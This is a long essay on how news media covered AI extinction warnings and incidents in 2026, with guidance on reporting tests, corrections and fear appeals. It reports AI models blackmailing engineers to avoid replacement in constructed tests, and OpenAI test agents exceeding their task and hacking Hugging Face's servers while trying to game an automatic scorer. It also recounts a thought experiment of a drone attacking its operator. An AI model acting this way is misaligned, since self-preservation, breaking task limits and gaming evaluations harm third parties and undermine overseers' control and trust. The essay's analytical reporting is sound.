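The pension column in The Irish Times got the deadline wrong but gave better context than most. It included the superforecasters' much lower estimate and an interview with Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book on prediction. She thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, but says estimates vary so much "because we are clueless".

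Other critics want less coverage of forecasts. The Fox News column criticises the networks for offering "Forecasts, not facts", and Warzel thinks the press should concentrate on what AI can do now. His advice would suit most product launches, but applied strictly, it would keep even sound warnings about future systems out of the news until those systems existed. Newsrooms already report election and economic forecasts, and they can report forecasts about AI too if they say who made them and what they are based on.

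### Why this resignation spread

Researchers had left AI companies with warnings before, including Jan Leike, who publicly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety when he left in 2024. According to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Coxon's thread had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Leike's. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* gives more than 125 million. A view on X means only that a post appeared on someone's screen, so these numbers do not show how many people read the thread.

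Coxon's own standing cannot explain the difference. Hardly anyone had heard of him, whereas Hinton was already among the most eminent people in the field when he left Google in 2023. Several other things had changed:

- Senior people who still worked at Anthropic publicly backed him. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, picks this out as the difference from earlier resignations.
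- AI agents had broken into other companies' systems over the summer, most notably at Hugging Face.
- Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted, according to Lambert.
- Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors of *AI 2027*, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day.
- Coxon had sought advice from friends and members of the AI safety community, who quickly amplified his posts, as Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports.

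Which of these mattered most is conjecture. Lambert compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, and says the events of 2026 had dried the ground out. He also thinks fear is the simplest story to sell. The Prospect essay suggests that the posts were "perhaps" a final straw for a public already uneasy about AI. Kasperson and colleagues' point that resignations "in conscience" arouse suspicion may also apply, but Leike resigned in conscience too, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

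All of these accounts fit the facts, and all were written after the outcome was known. The changes happened together, so nobody can tell from one case what would have happened without the hacks or without Hubinger's reply. Data on who shared the thread in its first hours, and whether it began to spread widely before or after Hubinger posted, would help distinguish between the accounts.

### Who benefits from the warnings

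Many people who disliked the coverage asked whose interests it served. The technology journalist Karl Bode makes the broadest case in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026). He argues that talk of doom helps companies overstate what their software can do, makes it easier to pass laws that protect them from competitors, and draws attention away from their other failings. He adds that news outlets get clicks without having to challenge anyone powerful.

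David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had made part of this case a year earlier. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening people to get rules written in its favour. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported a California safety law that exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. That exemption makes it unlikely that Anthropic supported the law to crush small competitors.

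After Coxon resigned, some supporters of faster AI development called his departure part of a coordinated plot to bring in global rules that favour the biggest companies. The Hindustan Times profile reports that some of the groups that amplified him have funders connected to effective altruism. It also reports his account that he decided to leave by himself and asked for advice afterwards. Lambert says he suspects that Coxon told advocacy groups of his plan in advance and asked them to spread the word. He calls the result "opportunistic media coordination", which he considers normal, and thinks nobody involved expected it to spread so far. The Japanese report *「AIが全人類を死なせる可能性」Anthropicの研究者から警告相次ぐ*, from ASCII.jp, says that no independent evidence had confirmed that political groups or funders organised the affair.

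Coxon had help with publicity, which companies have whole departments to handle. That help is far from proof that anyone paid for or directed his resignation.

He had a good answer to the charge of marketing. Anthropic's employees must stay six months before they receive any stock, according to Mint, and he left after four. He said he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. This does not answer the charge that he wants regulation, which he never hid.

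Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Hubinger and Amodei spoke. A warning that a company's future products might kill everyone could impress investors with how powerful those products will be, or it could scare investors and bring in regulators. Critics of the warnings have interests too. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said he admired Coxon's courage but condemned predictions of armageddon as irresponsible. Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, which would probably buy fewer if they slowed down.

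None of this shows whether the warnings are true. A company that sells smoke alarms profits when people worry about house fires, and house fires do kill people. An interest is a reason to check a claim more carefully, especially when there is little else to check. Other researchers can repeat a published experiment, whoever paid for it. Hubinger's 10 percent rests on his own judgement, and Coxon's report of what executives say in private rests on his word, so readers have to rely more on their motives and track records when assessing these claims.

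Bode is right that Coxon's thread offered no evidence that AI could kill everyone. But in questioning Coxon's motives, Bode also says Coxon believes that software has already become sentient and escaped control. Coxon did not claim this in his posts. He wrote about systems that will "soon" be superhuman, and he did not mention sentience.

O'Connell's essay shows how to disclose a financial interest. Before giving his view of the affair, he told readers that Anthropic owed him several thousand dollars from a legal settlement with authors. Readers can take that into account and still judge his argument on its merits.

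News organisations have interests to disclose too. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit whose donors have included Open Philanthropy, pays for early-career reporters to work in newsrooms such as Time's. It says that its donors have no influence over what those reporters write. Sceptics can point out that Open Philanthropy also funded groups that warn about catastrophic AI risk. Even if no donor sees a draft, paying for more reporters on a subject is likely to produce more coverage of it, and so affects which stories newsrooms select. Some publishers also have financial ties to AI companies. OpenAI has signed deals to pay several of the large ones for the use of their articles, including News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal. A note at the end of the relevant articles would inform readers of either kind of funding, though it would not show whether an article was wrong.

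### How long the attention lasts

The economist Anthony Downs described how public interest in a problem rises and falls in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). His "issue-attention cycle" has five stages:

1. The problem exists and specialists worry about it, but the public pays little attention.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, which becomes enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost, and who would have to give something up.
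4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, frightened or bored, and another issue takes over.
5. The problem enters a long period of lesser attention, with occasional revivals.

Downs thought this happened mainly to problems that do not directly harm most people, and whose causes benefit a majority or a powerful minority. Catastrophic AI risk fits both conditions well, since nobody has yet experienced the catastrophe and many people use or profit from AI. Simon describes a similar "hype cycle" in AI news, which begins with wild expectations, splits into utopian and dystopian stories, and becomes more nuanced only after some months, as interest cools.

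September 2026 began much as Downs would have expected. Alarm spread within days, and the heads of rival companies agreed almost at once that development should slow down. The costs soon came up. Trump rejected new limits, and China dismissed the executives' concerns as "fearmongering". By 24 September, Bode was writing that nothing had changed.

A month later, the subject appeared in an Irish Times column about the word "doomsday". The headline of *AI apocalypse?* (2026) called the end of the world "one of humanity's oldest catch cries", and the subheading said that dire predictions had accompanied every supposedly dangerous advance. That history is a reason to be wary of people who predict the end of the world, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because nobody would be alive to look back on a prediction of extinction that had come true.

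One column is not enough to show that interest had collapsed, and Sandle was still reporting a new survey of AI researchers in November. A collapse is also hard to predict from Downs's essay, which he based on his reading of American politics, especially the environmental movement, and which gives no timetable for the stages of the cycle. He did expect problems that had been through the cycle to receive more attention afterwards than those the public had never discovered. That matches the years after the 2023 statement on extinction, when interest fell but was not confined to specialists again.

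When a topic is getting a lot of attention, news organisations can also treat old information as news. Portfolio presented AI Impacts' survey from December 2024 to Hungarian readers under a headline saying that the tech companies' rebels were not the only ones who were afraid. The researchers had answered the survey long before Coxon resigned, so they could not have been reacting to him, but readers could not tell this from the headline alone.

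## Reporting laboratory tests and incidents, and correcting errors

Unlike Hubinger's estimate, tests and incidents leave records that anyone can compare with the coverage. Some of the worst mistakes are about what kind of thing happened. A story about an AI system turning on people may describe any of these:

- a thought experiment, in which someone works out what a system might do and nobody runs anything
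- a constructed test, in which researchers build an artificial situation to see how a system behaves in it
- an unplanned event during testing, in which a system does something its testers did not intend, possibly to people outside the test
- harm in ordinary use, in which a product hurts someone while customers are using it normally

A thought experiment can show that an outcome is plausible, but it can't show that any real system behaves that way. A constructed test shows what particular systems do in one situation. An unplanned event shows that the behaviour can occur without anyone arranging it, though perhaps only with safeguards switched off. Estimating how often customers come to harm requires records of ordinary use and the number of people using the product.

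The same five questions apply to all of them:

| | Thought experiment | Constructed test | Unplanned event during testing | Harm in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was the setting? | Imaginary | The scenario, and which options the researchers removed | What the testers meant to isolate, and what the system reached | The product, its version and its safeguards |
| What were the instructions? | The goal the author imagined | The goal, and any pressure to achieve it | The task and its limits | What the user asked for |
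| How many runs? | None | The number for each model | The number of runs or agents | The number of users, if known |
| How often did it happen? | No rate exists | The share of runs | How many took part, out of how many | Known cases, and whether others may have gone unreported |
| Who checked? | Whose reasoning it is, and who disputes it | Whether outsiders repeated the test | Who investigated, and with what access | The victim, the company, a court or a regulator |

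If an answer isn't public, the reporter can say so.

### The Air Force drone

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference on military aviation in London. The Society's write-up, Robinson and Bridgewater's *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, reported that he had described a "simulated test" in which a drone had the task of destroying missile sites, but a human had to approve each strike. Training had rewarded the drone for destroying sites, so when its operator refused a strike, it attacked the operator. When it learned that it would lose points for that, it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using to stop it. According to Fear of Landing's *Be Nice to Your Drone*, the passage ran under the heading "Is Skynet here already?", after the AI that tries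 to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films.

On 2 June the Society added a correction in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke". The events he had described came from a thought experiment outside the military and had not happened, even in a simulation. The Air Force had never tested an armed AI system in this way. Hamilton still considered the outcome plausible.

A journalist could probably have avoided the mistake by asking Hamilton how many times the Air Force had run the simulation, since it had never run one. Copying the Society's account word for word would have repeated the mistake.

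The thought experiment is reasonable. Like the agent that ignored a coin after researchers moved it, the imaginary drone pursues what its training rewarded instead of what people wanted. But a reader who thinks the Air Force watched this happen will mistake an argument for evidence about a real system.

### The blackmail tests

In 2025 Anthropic published results from a constructed test of its model Claude Opus 4. The test gave the model access to emails implying that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In these scenarios the model would "often attempt to blackmail the engineer", according to Anthropic's report on the model, which Willison quotes in *Agentic Misalignment*. He adds that this attracted a lot of media attention.

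Anthropic then extended the work to competitors' models. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) placed 16 models from several developers in imaginary companies, where they had harmless business goals and could read sensitive information and send emails without asking anyone. In some scenarios the model faced replacement by an updated version, and in others the company's new direction conflicted with the model's goal. According to highlights reprinted by beSpacific, models from every developer resorted to harmful acts "in at least some cases" when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve the goal.

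VentureBeat's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate against executives* reported blackmail rates of 65 to 96 percent for leading models when they faced both the goal conflict and the threat of replacement. Those are shares of runs in a scenario designed to leave the model few alternatives. They do not mean that 96 percent of models are blackmailers, or that an office assistant has a 96 percent chance of blackmailing its user. If, for illustration, one business in 100,000 using such a system created these conditions by accident, only about one in 104,000 would face blackmail, even at a rate of 96 percent. Nobody knows how often such conditions actually occur, and they could become more common as companies give AI systems more access and less supervision.

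The number of runs matters too. A rate of 96 percent could mean 24 runs out of 25 or 960 out of 1,000. With only 25 runs, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 80 percent.

According to an online summary of the paper by Lynch and colleagues, models in such roles "consistently resort to" blackmail and espionage. That wording fairly describes a 96 percent rate, but the summary leaves out the more important condition that harmful acts were the only way to succeed. VentureBeat's phrase "deliberately chose" suggests a human state of mind. A reporter can avoid the argument over whether the system has one by describing what it wrote and did.

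People can also dismiss the result too easily because the scenario was artificial. A crash test is useful to car buyers because it shows what happens when a car hits a wall, even though it doesn't measure how often drivers hit walls. The blackmail tests showed that the models' safety training did not reliably prevent blackmail under pressure. The paper had co-authors from University College London and the Canadian institute Mila as well as Anthropic, but an independent check would require a separate team to repeat the tests.

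### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was also running a test when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but nobody had planned the break-in, and the servers belonged to a real company. The evaluation, ExploitGym, measures how well AI systems can attack software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. On 26 August it published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR published its own findings the same day in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

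Together, these documents answer most of the five questions. The agents were instructed to attack one target through one specified weakness and warned that other approaches would fail, but many of the tasks could not be completed that way. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. OpenAI states in its technical report that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

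"Most agents attacked" and "few agents attacked" could both be true, depending on which group the attackers are compared with. The 700 agents that attacked were about 58 percent of those that used the board, but at most 3.5 percent of the total if OpenAI launched 20,000 or more. Most of the others probably never found the board, so the fact that they didn't attack is weak evidence of restraint.

The independent check was serious but limited. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and covered about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI did not pay METR but gave it free computing credits, and the team used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI also set the dates METR could examine and was allowed to remove confidential information. The records were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading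 to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had said in July that investigators should ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. That question was outside the scope of the August investigation.

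#### "Rogue"

Early coverage was often dramatic. ndurner, in *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, notes that Deutsche Welle said a model "went rogue" and that TIME asked how OpenAI had "lost control". Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) still referred to the "rogue AI incident" after the technical report came out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) covered the same report but led with what the company had missed.

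"Rogue" can mean that the agents broke the limits of their task, that they turned malicious, or that nobody could stop them. They did break the limits, and many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope before joining it. But METR traced their behaviour to attempts to fool the test's automatic scorer, not to hostility towards Hugging Face. People could also stop them, though slowly. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, but OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until 19 July, by which time agents had broken into more of OpenAI's systems.

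Two experts quoted in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* disagreed about whether to call the agent "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, said the agent had been "asked to do something, and it did it". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, since hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to finish the task. METR's later description of the instructions supports Hobbhahn. A headline writer could avoid the dispute with "OpenAI's agents broke test rules and hacked another company".

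#### "Only a configuration error"

Others blamed the people who ran the test. Security specialists told the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI had failed to isolate the test properly. Origo's *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026) soon carried the story in Hungarian, and Сизов's *Помилка OpenAI призвела до злому Hugging Face на базі штучного інтелекту* (2026) carried it in Ukrainian. Newport's blog post *Did OpenAI’s New Model Go Rogue*, published before the August reports, concluded that there was no rogue agent and that the real issue was OpenAI's "sloppiness". *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, which the security engineer Horatau (2026) wrote after reading OpenAI's report, still called the incident an operational failure "rather than an AI capability result".

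A lot of evidence points to human error. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board. On 27 June, staff investigated an alert about similar activity and decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in this test. OpenAI says the monitoring system it was using by late August would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems, though by then it had improved its monitoring with hindsight. It also found that the controls and instructions used in ChatGPT could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure.

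It is wrong to blame the attack only on weak barriers, which explain how the agents could reach Hugging Face but not why they attacked it. Some agents faced the same barriers and declined to join. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." So the setup alone did not determine what an agent did, although METR found that more than 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the board took part. OpenAI blamed both its safeguards and its models' behaviour. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* summed this up as a failure of alignment as much as of security.

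A company might prefer to blame its technology. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, said in The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026) that describing an agent as acting on its own shifted some of the blame away from OpenAI. He was right that people decided to switch off the safeguards.

The break-in at Hugging Face was real, though some people thought little had happened. One commentator quoted in SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa* argued that both companies looked great, since OpenAI could show off a frightening ability while appearing responsible. OpenAI may have benefited from the publicity, but that doesn't mean the break-in was staged. Alderson pointed out in *The first known runaway AI agent* that Hugging Face had announced the breach five days before OpenAI admitted its part, and Platformer's *A big week for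 AI denialism* added that law enforcement had become involved. Dismissing the incident as a stunt was the opposite of the mistake in the drone story, which presented an idea as a test that had taken place.

#### What changed between July and September

Some early claims were wrong or incomplete. Fortune (2026) published one of them on 29 July, after Hugging Face released its own account. Later retellings added errors, as in Townhall's *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026), which relied on an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

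| Claim | Where it appeared | What the August documents say |
|---|---|---|
| The AI "didn't know it was hacking" | Fortune, July | Agents wrote that the attack was out of scope, then joined it |
| The AI followed its instructions | Cools in The Korea Times, July | The instructions allowed only one specified method |
| The agents wanted to steal the answers | The Korea Times, July | METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI gives more weight to the search for answers |
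| It was "one model run 1,200 times" | Townhall, September | About 95 percent of the attackers were copies of one model, but the agents on the board exchanged over 70,000 messages and files and divided up the work |
| 93 percent of the activity involved tasks that no AI model had solved | Townhall, September | 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were ones that none of OpenAI's models had solved |

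Reporters had good reason to believe the story about stealing answers, because it came from OpenAI's first statement. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* quotes that statement, in which the company said the model had looked for secret information "to cheat the evaluation".

Selective quotation could also make one expert seem to hold opposite views. In July, Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University told The Korea Times that the attack showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen in a language model's cyber operations. In August, The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* quoted him as saying that "the front door was left open". The two statements are compatible because the second was about some of the accounts the agents had reached on other services, but a reader who saw only one would misjudge his view.

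### How well corrections work

Someone who accepts a correction may go on thinking as if the original claim were true. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, and First Draft's *The psychology of misinformation* describes it as one reason corrections are so difficult. For example, a person might know that the Air Force never ran Hamilton's simulation and still feel that military drones have a history of attacking their operators.

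The size of the effect is uncertain. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections did not entirely remove the influence of false information. The remaining influence was small, with a correlation of 0.05 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), and only just statistically significant.

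Chan and Albarracín reached a less encouraging result for false claims about science. Their *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (2023) covered 60,861 participants and concluded that attempts to correct such claims were, on average, not successful. The average benefit was 0.11 standard deviations, with a margin of error that ran from a slight harm to a modest benefit. If that average is right, a randomly chosen person who saw a correction would have a more accurate belief than someone who did not about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if corrections had no effect.

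These small numbers have opposite implications. Walter and Tukachinsky measured how much influence the false claim still had after a correction, so a small number means that little influence remained, while Chan and Albarracín measured how much the correction helped, so a small number means that it helped only a little.

The finding that corrections had no significant effect on science misinformation is also disputed. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) challenged it in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, and Chan and Albarracin (2025) restated their conclusion in a reply. Walter and Murphy, in *How to Unring the Bell*, had earlier found that corrections had a moderate effect across several subjects, but that real-world misinformation was harder to correct than claims invented for an experiment. That is a reason for caution about how well corrections will work for AI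 stories, which people meet in the real world and often already have opinions about.

### Writing a correction

The meta-analyses agree better on what helps. Walter and Murphy found that appeals to coherence worked better than fact-checking or appeals to credibility. A coherent correction gives people another explanation to put in place of the false one. "The drone simulation did not happen" leaves them wondering why a colonel said it did. A better version would be:

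> Correction, 2 June 2023: An earlier version of this article said that a US Air Force drone had attacked its operator in a simulation. No simulation took place. Colonel Tucker Hamilton was describing a thought experiment and says he misspoke.

It states the false claim only once, since repetition can make a claim more believable.

Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the false information. They worked less well after a delay, after the claim had been repeated several times, or when people had first heard it from a credible source. An editor should therefore ask the original speaker to correct the error, and quickly publish the correction wherever the error spread, including the headline, the page title, any automatic summary, and the social media account that posted the link. Someone who saw only the post will not see a note at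 the bottom of the article. The editor should also tell any outlet that translated or copied the story about the correction.

Dating each update lets readers work out which version someone else was quoting. OpenAI (2026) put updates dated 29 July and 26 August at the top of its first statement about Hugging Face, so people who follow an old link can see there is newer information. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach observes that the company's changes to its account were not in themselves evidence of failure, though making them silently would have been a failure.

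Articles that reported Hamilton's simulation as real need a correction, because it never took place. Fortune's claim that the AI did not know it was hacking was a reasonable reading of Hugging Face's account, and METR's evidence against it came four weeks later. A change to that claim could fairly be labelled an "update", as long as the note tells readers that the claim no longer holds. A writer who called the incident only a configuration error in July should add a note, just as a writer who said the AI had turned malicious should.

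### Corrections to the drone story

The Royal Aeronautical Society did well by these standards. It added a dated correction to the original report, which explained what Hamilton had really described and included his admission that he had misspoken. The correction's one flaw is its date format, "2/6/23", which most Americans would read as 6 February, more than three months before the conference.

People who had passed the story on were less consistent:

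- On his blog, Willison (2023) had quoted the passage on 1 June. He added an update directly below it, explaining that the test had turned out to be a thought experiment. The update has no date and does not explain how the mistake happened.
- Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* includes the Society's correction in full, but the headline still presents the killing as something that happened.
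- A later article, reposted as Lifeboat Foundation's *The Military’s Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence*, says that Hamilton "seemed to describe" a simulation. This is accurate about the talk, and it warns readers that the appearance may be misleading.

These examples show how easily a correction can appear on the same page as an uncorrected headline, but they are not evidence of how newspapers and broadcasters handled the story.

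## What warnings do to the people who hear them

Even an accurate warning may not have the effect its author wants. Some critics say that talk of extinction paralyses people, or distracts them from the harms AI already causes. Some people who accept the danger worry that the public will stop listening if no catastrophe comes soon. Researchers have tested parts of these claims, though mostly with warnings about disease, climate change and tornadoes.

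### Fear and efficacy

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change attitudes or behaviour by describing a threat, such as a leaflet that describes lung cancer and urges smokers to quit. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* summarises the extended parallel process model, one of the most widely used theories of how such messages work. In this model, a frightened smoker may try to control the danger by quitting or control the fear by rejecting the leaflet. Which they do depends largely on efficacy, their belief that a response to the threat would work (response efficacy) and that they can carry it out (self-efficacy).

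*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. The experiments ran from 1962 to 2014, according to the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015). On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. With an effect that size, a randomly chosen person who saw the frightening message would follow its advice more closely than someone from the comparison group about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the message had no effect.

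Messages that included a statement about efficacy had an effect of 0.43. Those without one had weaker effects, but Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. They also found no support for the old idea that very frightening messages work less well than moderately frightening ones.

A later analysis separated the two kinds of efficacy. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, examined 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants:

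| What the message told people | Effect with this information | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended response works | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| You are able to carry it out | 0.29 | 0.31 |

Telling people that the recommended response worked seemed to help, but telling them that they could carry it out made no difference. The second result is less certain, because hardly any experiments have varied the two kinds of information separately.

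*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute over whether fear appeals work. Opponents argue that such appeals provoke defensive reactions and rarely succeed. Even if fear appeals work on average, some can backfire. *Going with the Grain of Cognition* gives the example of a trial by Nyhan and colleagues, in which parents who read a dramatic story about a baby endangered by measles became more likely to believe that the vaccine had serious side effects.

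The opponents' best evidence may be that researchers seldom check what people do after hearing a warning. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and its fear appeal made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

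### The dispute over climate messages

Climate campaigners have argued for years about whether fear leads people to act. In July 2017, New York magazine published David Wallace-Wells's "The Uninhabitable Earth", an article about the worst that warming could do. Wallace-Wells thought people were not nearly alarmed enough. The climate scientist Michael Mann and two co-authors replied in the Washington Post that doomsday scenarios were as harmful as denial, because people who think disaster is inevitable see no reason to act.

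Some research supports Mann. Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole reported in 2009 that frightening pictures caught people's attention and made climate change seem important, but also left them feeling least able to do anything about it. This was a small British study, and people who feel helpless do not necessarily give up.

A much larger experiment, published in 2024, had more mixed results. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested eleven kinds of message on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. A "doom and gloom" message increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media more than any other. But no message got people to put more effort into a tedious task that paid for tree planting, and several reduced their effort. Counting only shares would therefore have overstated the gloomy message's success.

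Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of 0.06 for fear appeals about the environment, compared with 0.55 for those about cancer. The environmental figure comes from only eleven comparisons, but it suggests that these messages mostly had little effect in either direction.

### A threat that individuals cannot avert

AI risk is more like climate change than cancer, because people cannot protect themselves from a loss of control by changing their own habits, as a smoker can by quitting. The actions open to most people are political, such as signing a petition, writing to a representative or voting, and they work only if enough other people join in and the policy reduces the danger. Four-fifths of the comparisons in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis concerned health, so the average effect they found would probably be smaller for AI.

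Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals worked better when they recommended doing something once than when they recommended doing it repeatedly. This result may carry over to AI warnings better than others, because a warning can recommend a one-time action such as signing a petition.

The importance of response efficacy makes it harder to be both accurate and persuasive about AI risk. A health leaflet can truthfully say that condoms prevent HIV infection, but nobody has comparable evidence that a pause in AI development would prevent extinction. A campaign that promises this may persuade more people by overstating the evidence. A more honest message would describe the action and the disagreement about it. For example, The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence and that President Trump rejected the idea because he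 thinks America should lead the AI race. A message that includes both facts gives readers something to write to their senator about without promising that it will work.

### The distraction objection

Many critics object that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender list wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, and call these "the real threat of artificial intelligence". They accuse companies of using research on imaginary scenarios to "misdirect regulatory attention". Bender repeated the charge to the BBC in 2026, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*. She described the companies as "saying 'look over here'" while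 they damage the environment and exploit workers.

The objection applies even to sincere warnings. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) thinks Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, but he cites Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who says such claims may create a smokescreen "whether intentionally or not".

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* breaks the objection into two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, lets companies frame that debate around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that these effects distract from present harms. The paper replies that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment, and that more money could pay for work on both kinds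 of risk. One of its seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, so he has an interest in the outcome. That has no bearing on whether the replies are sound. However, they show only that the objection is unproven, and it could still be true.

#### Three experiments

The best direct test comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in total:

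1. In February, they recruited 3,000 Americans.
2. In May, they recruited 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain.
3. In June, they recruited 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four main groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were about the existential risks of AI, another's were about its immediate risks, and the third's were about its benefits. The fourth group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the results.

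Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If these headlines also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms such as bias and misinformation should have fallen:

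| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Clear after adjusting for the number of tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
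| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

Only one of the seven changes was in the direction the critics would predict, and it did not appear again in the larger third experiment. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the effect on perceived impact in that experiment between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a large distraction effect is unlikely. People also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

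#### What the experiments leave open

The title of Hoes and Gilardi's paper claims more than this. Their participants read five headlines once, and weeks of coverage like that of September 2026 might have a different effect. A rating scale also lets people avoid choosing between the two kinds of risk, since they can give both eight out of ten, but a parliamentary committee with one free afternoon has to decide how much of it to spend on each.

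Hanna and Bender were writing mainly about regulators, so a test of public concern does not address their argument. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

The study of 27 countries described earlier suggests that existential risks had not crowded other harms out of the news before 2026. To test the claim about lawmakers, researchers could count the hours legislatures spent on each kind of harm before and after a wave of warnings, but they would have to separate the effect of the warnings from everything else that changed, including the technology. Some laws might also address both existential risks and other harms. For example, rules that let outsiders test AI models could help find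 bias as well as dangerous abilities.

### Which messages people say would move them

Some people who want the public to act on catastrophic AI risk have concluded that they should talk about other topics instead. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. The aim was to find what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative.

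Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. Inequality, mental health and existential risk did worst. Existential risk came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

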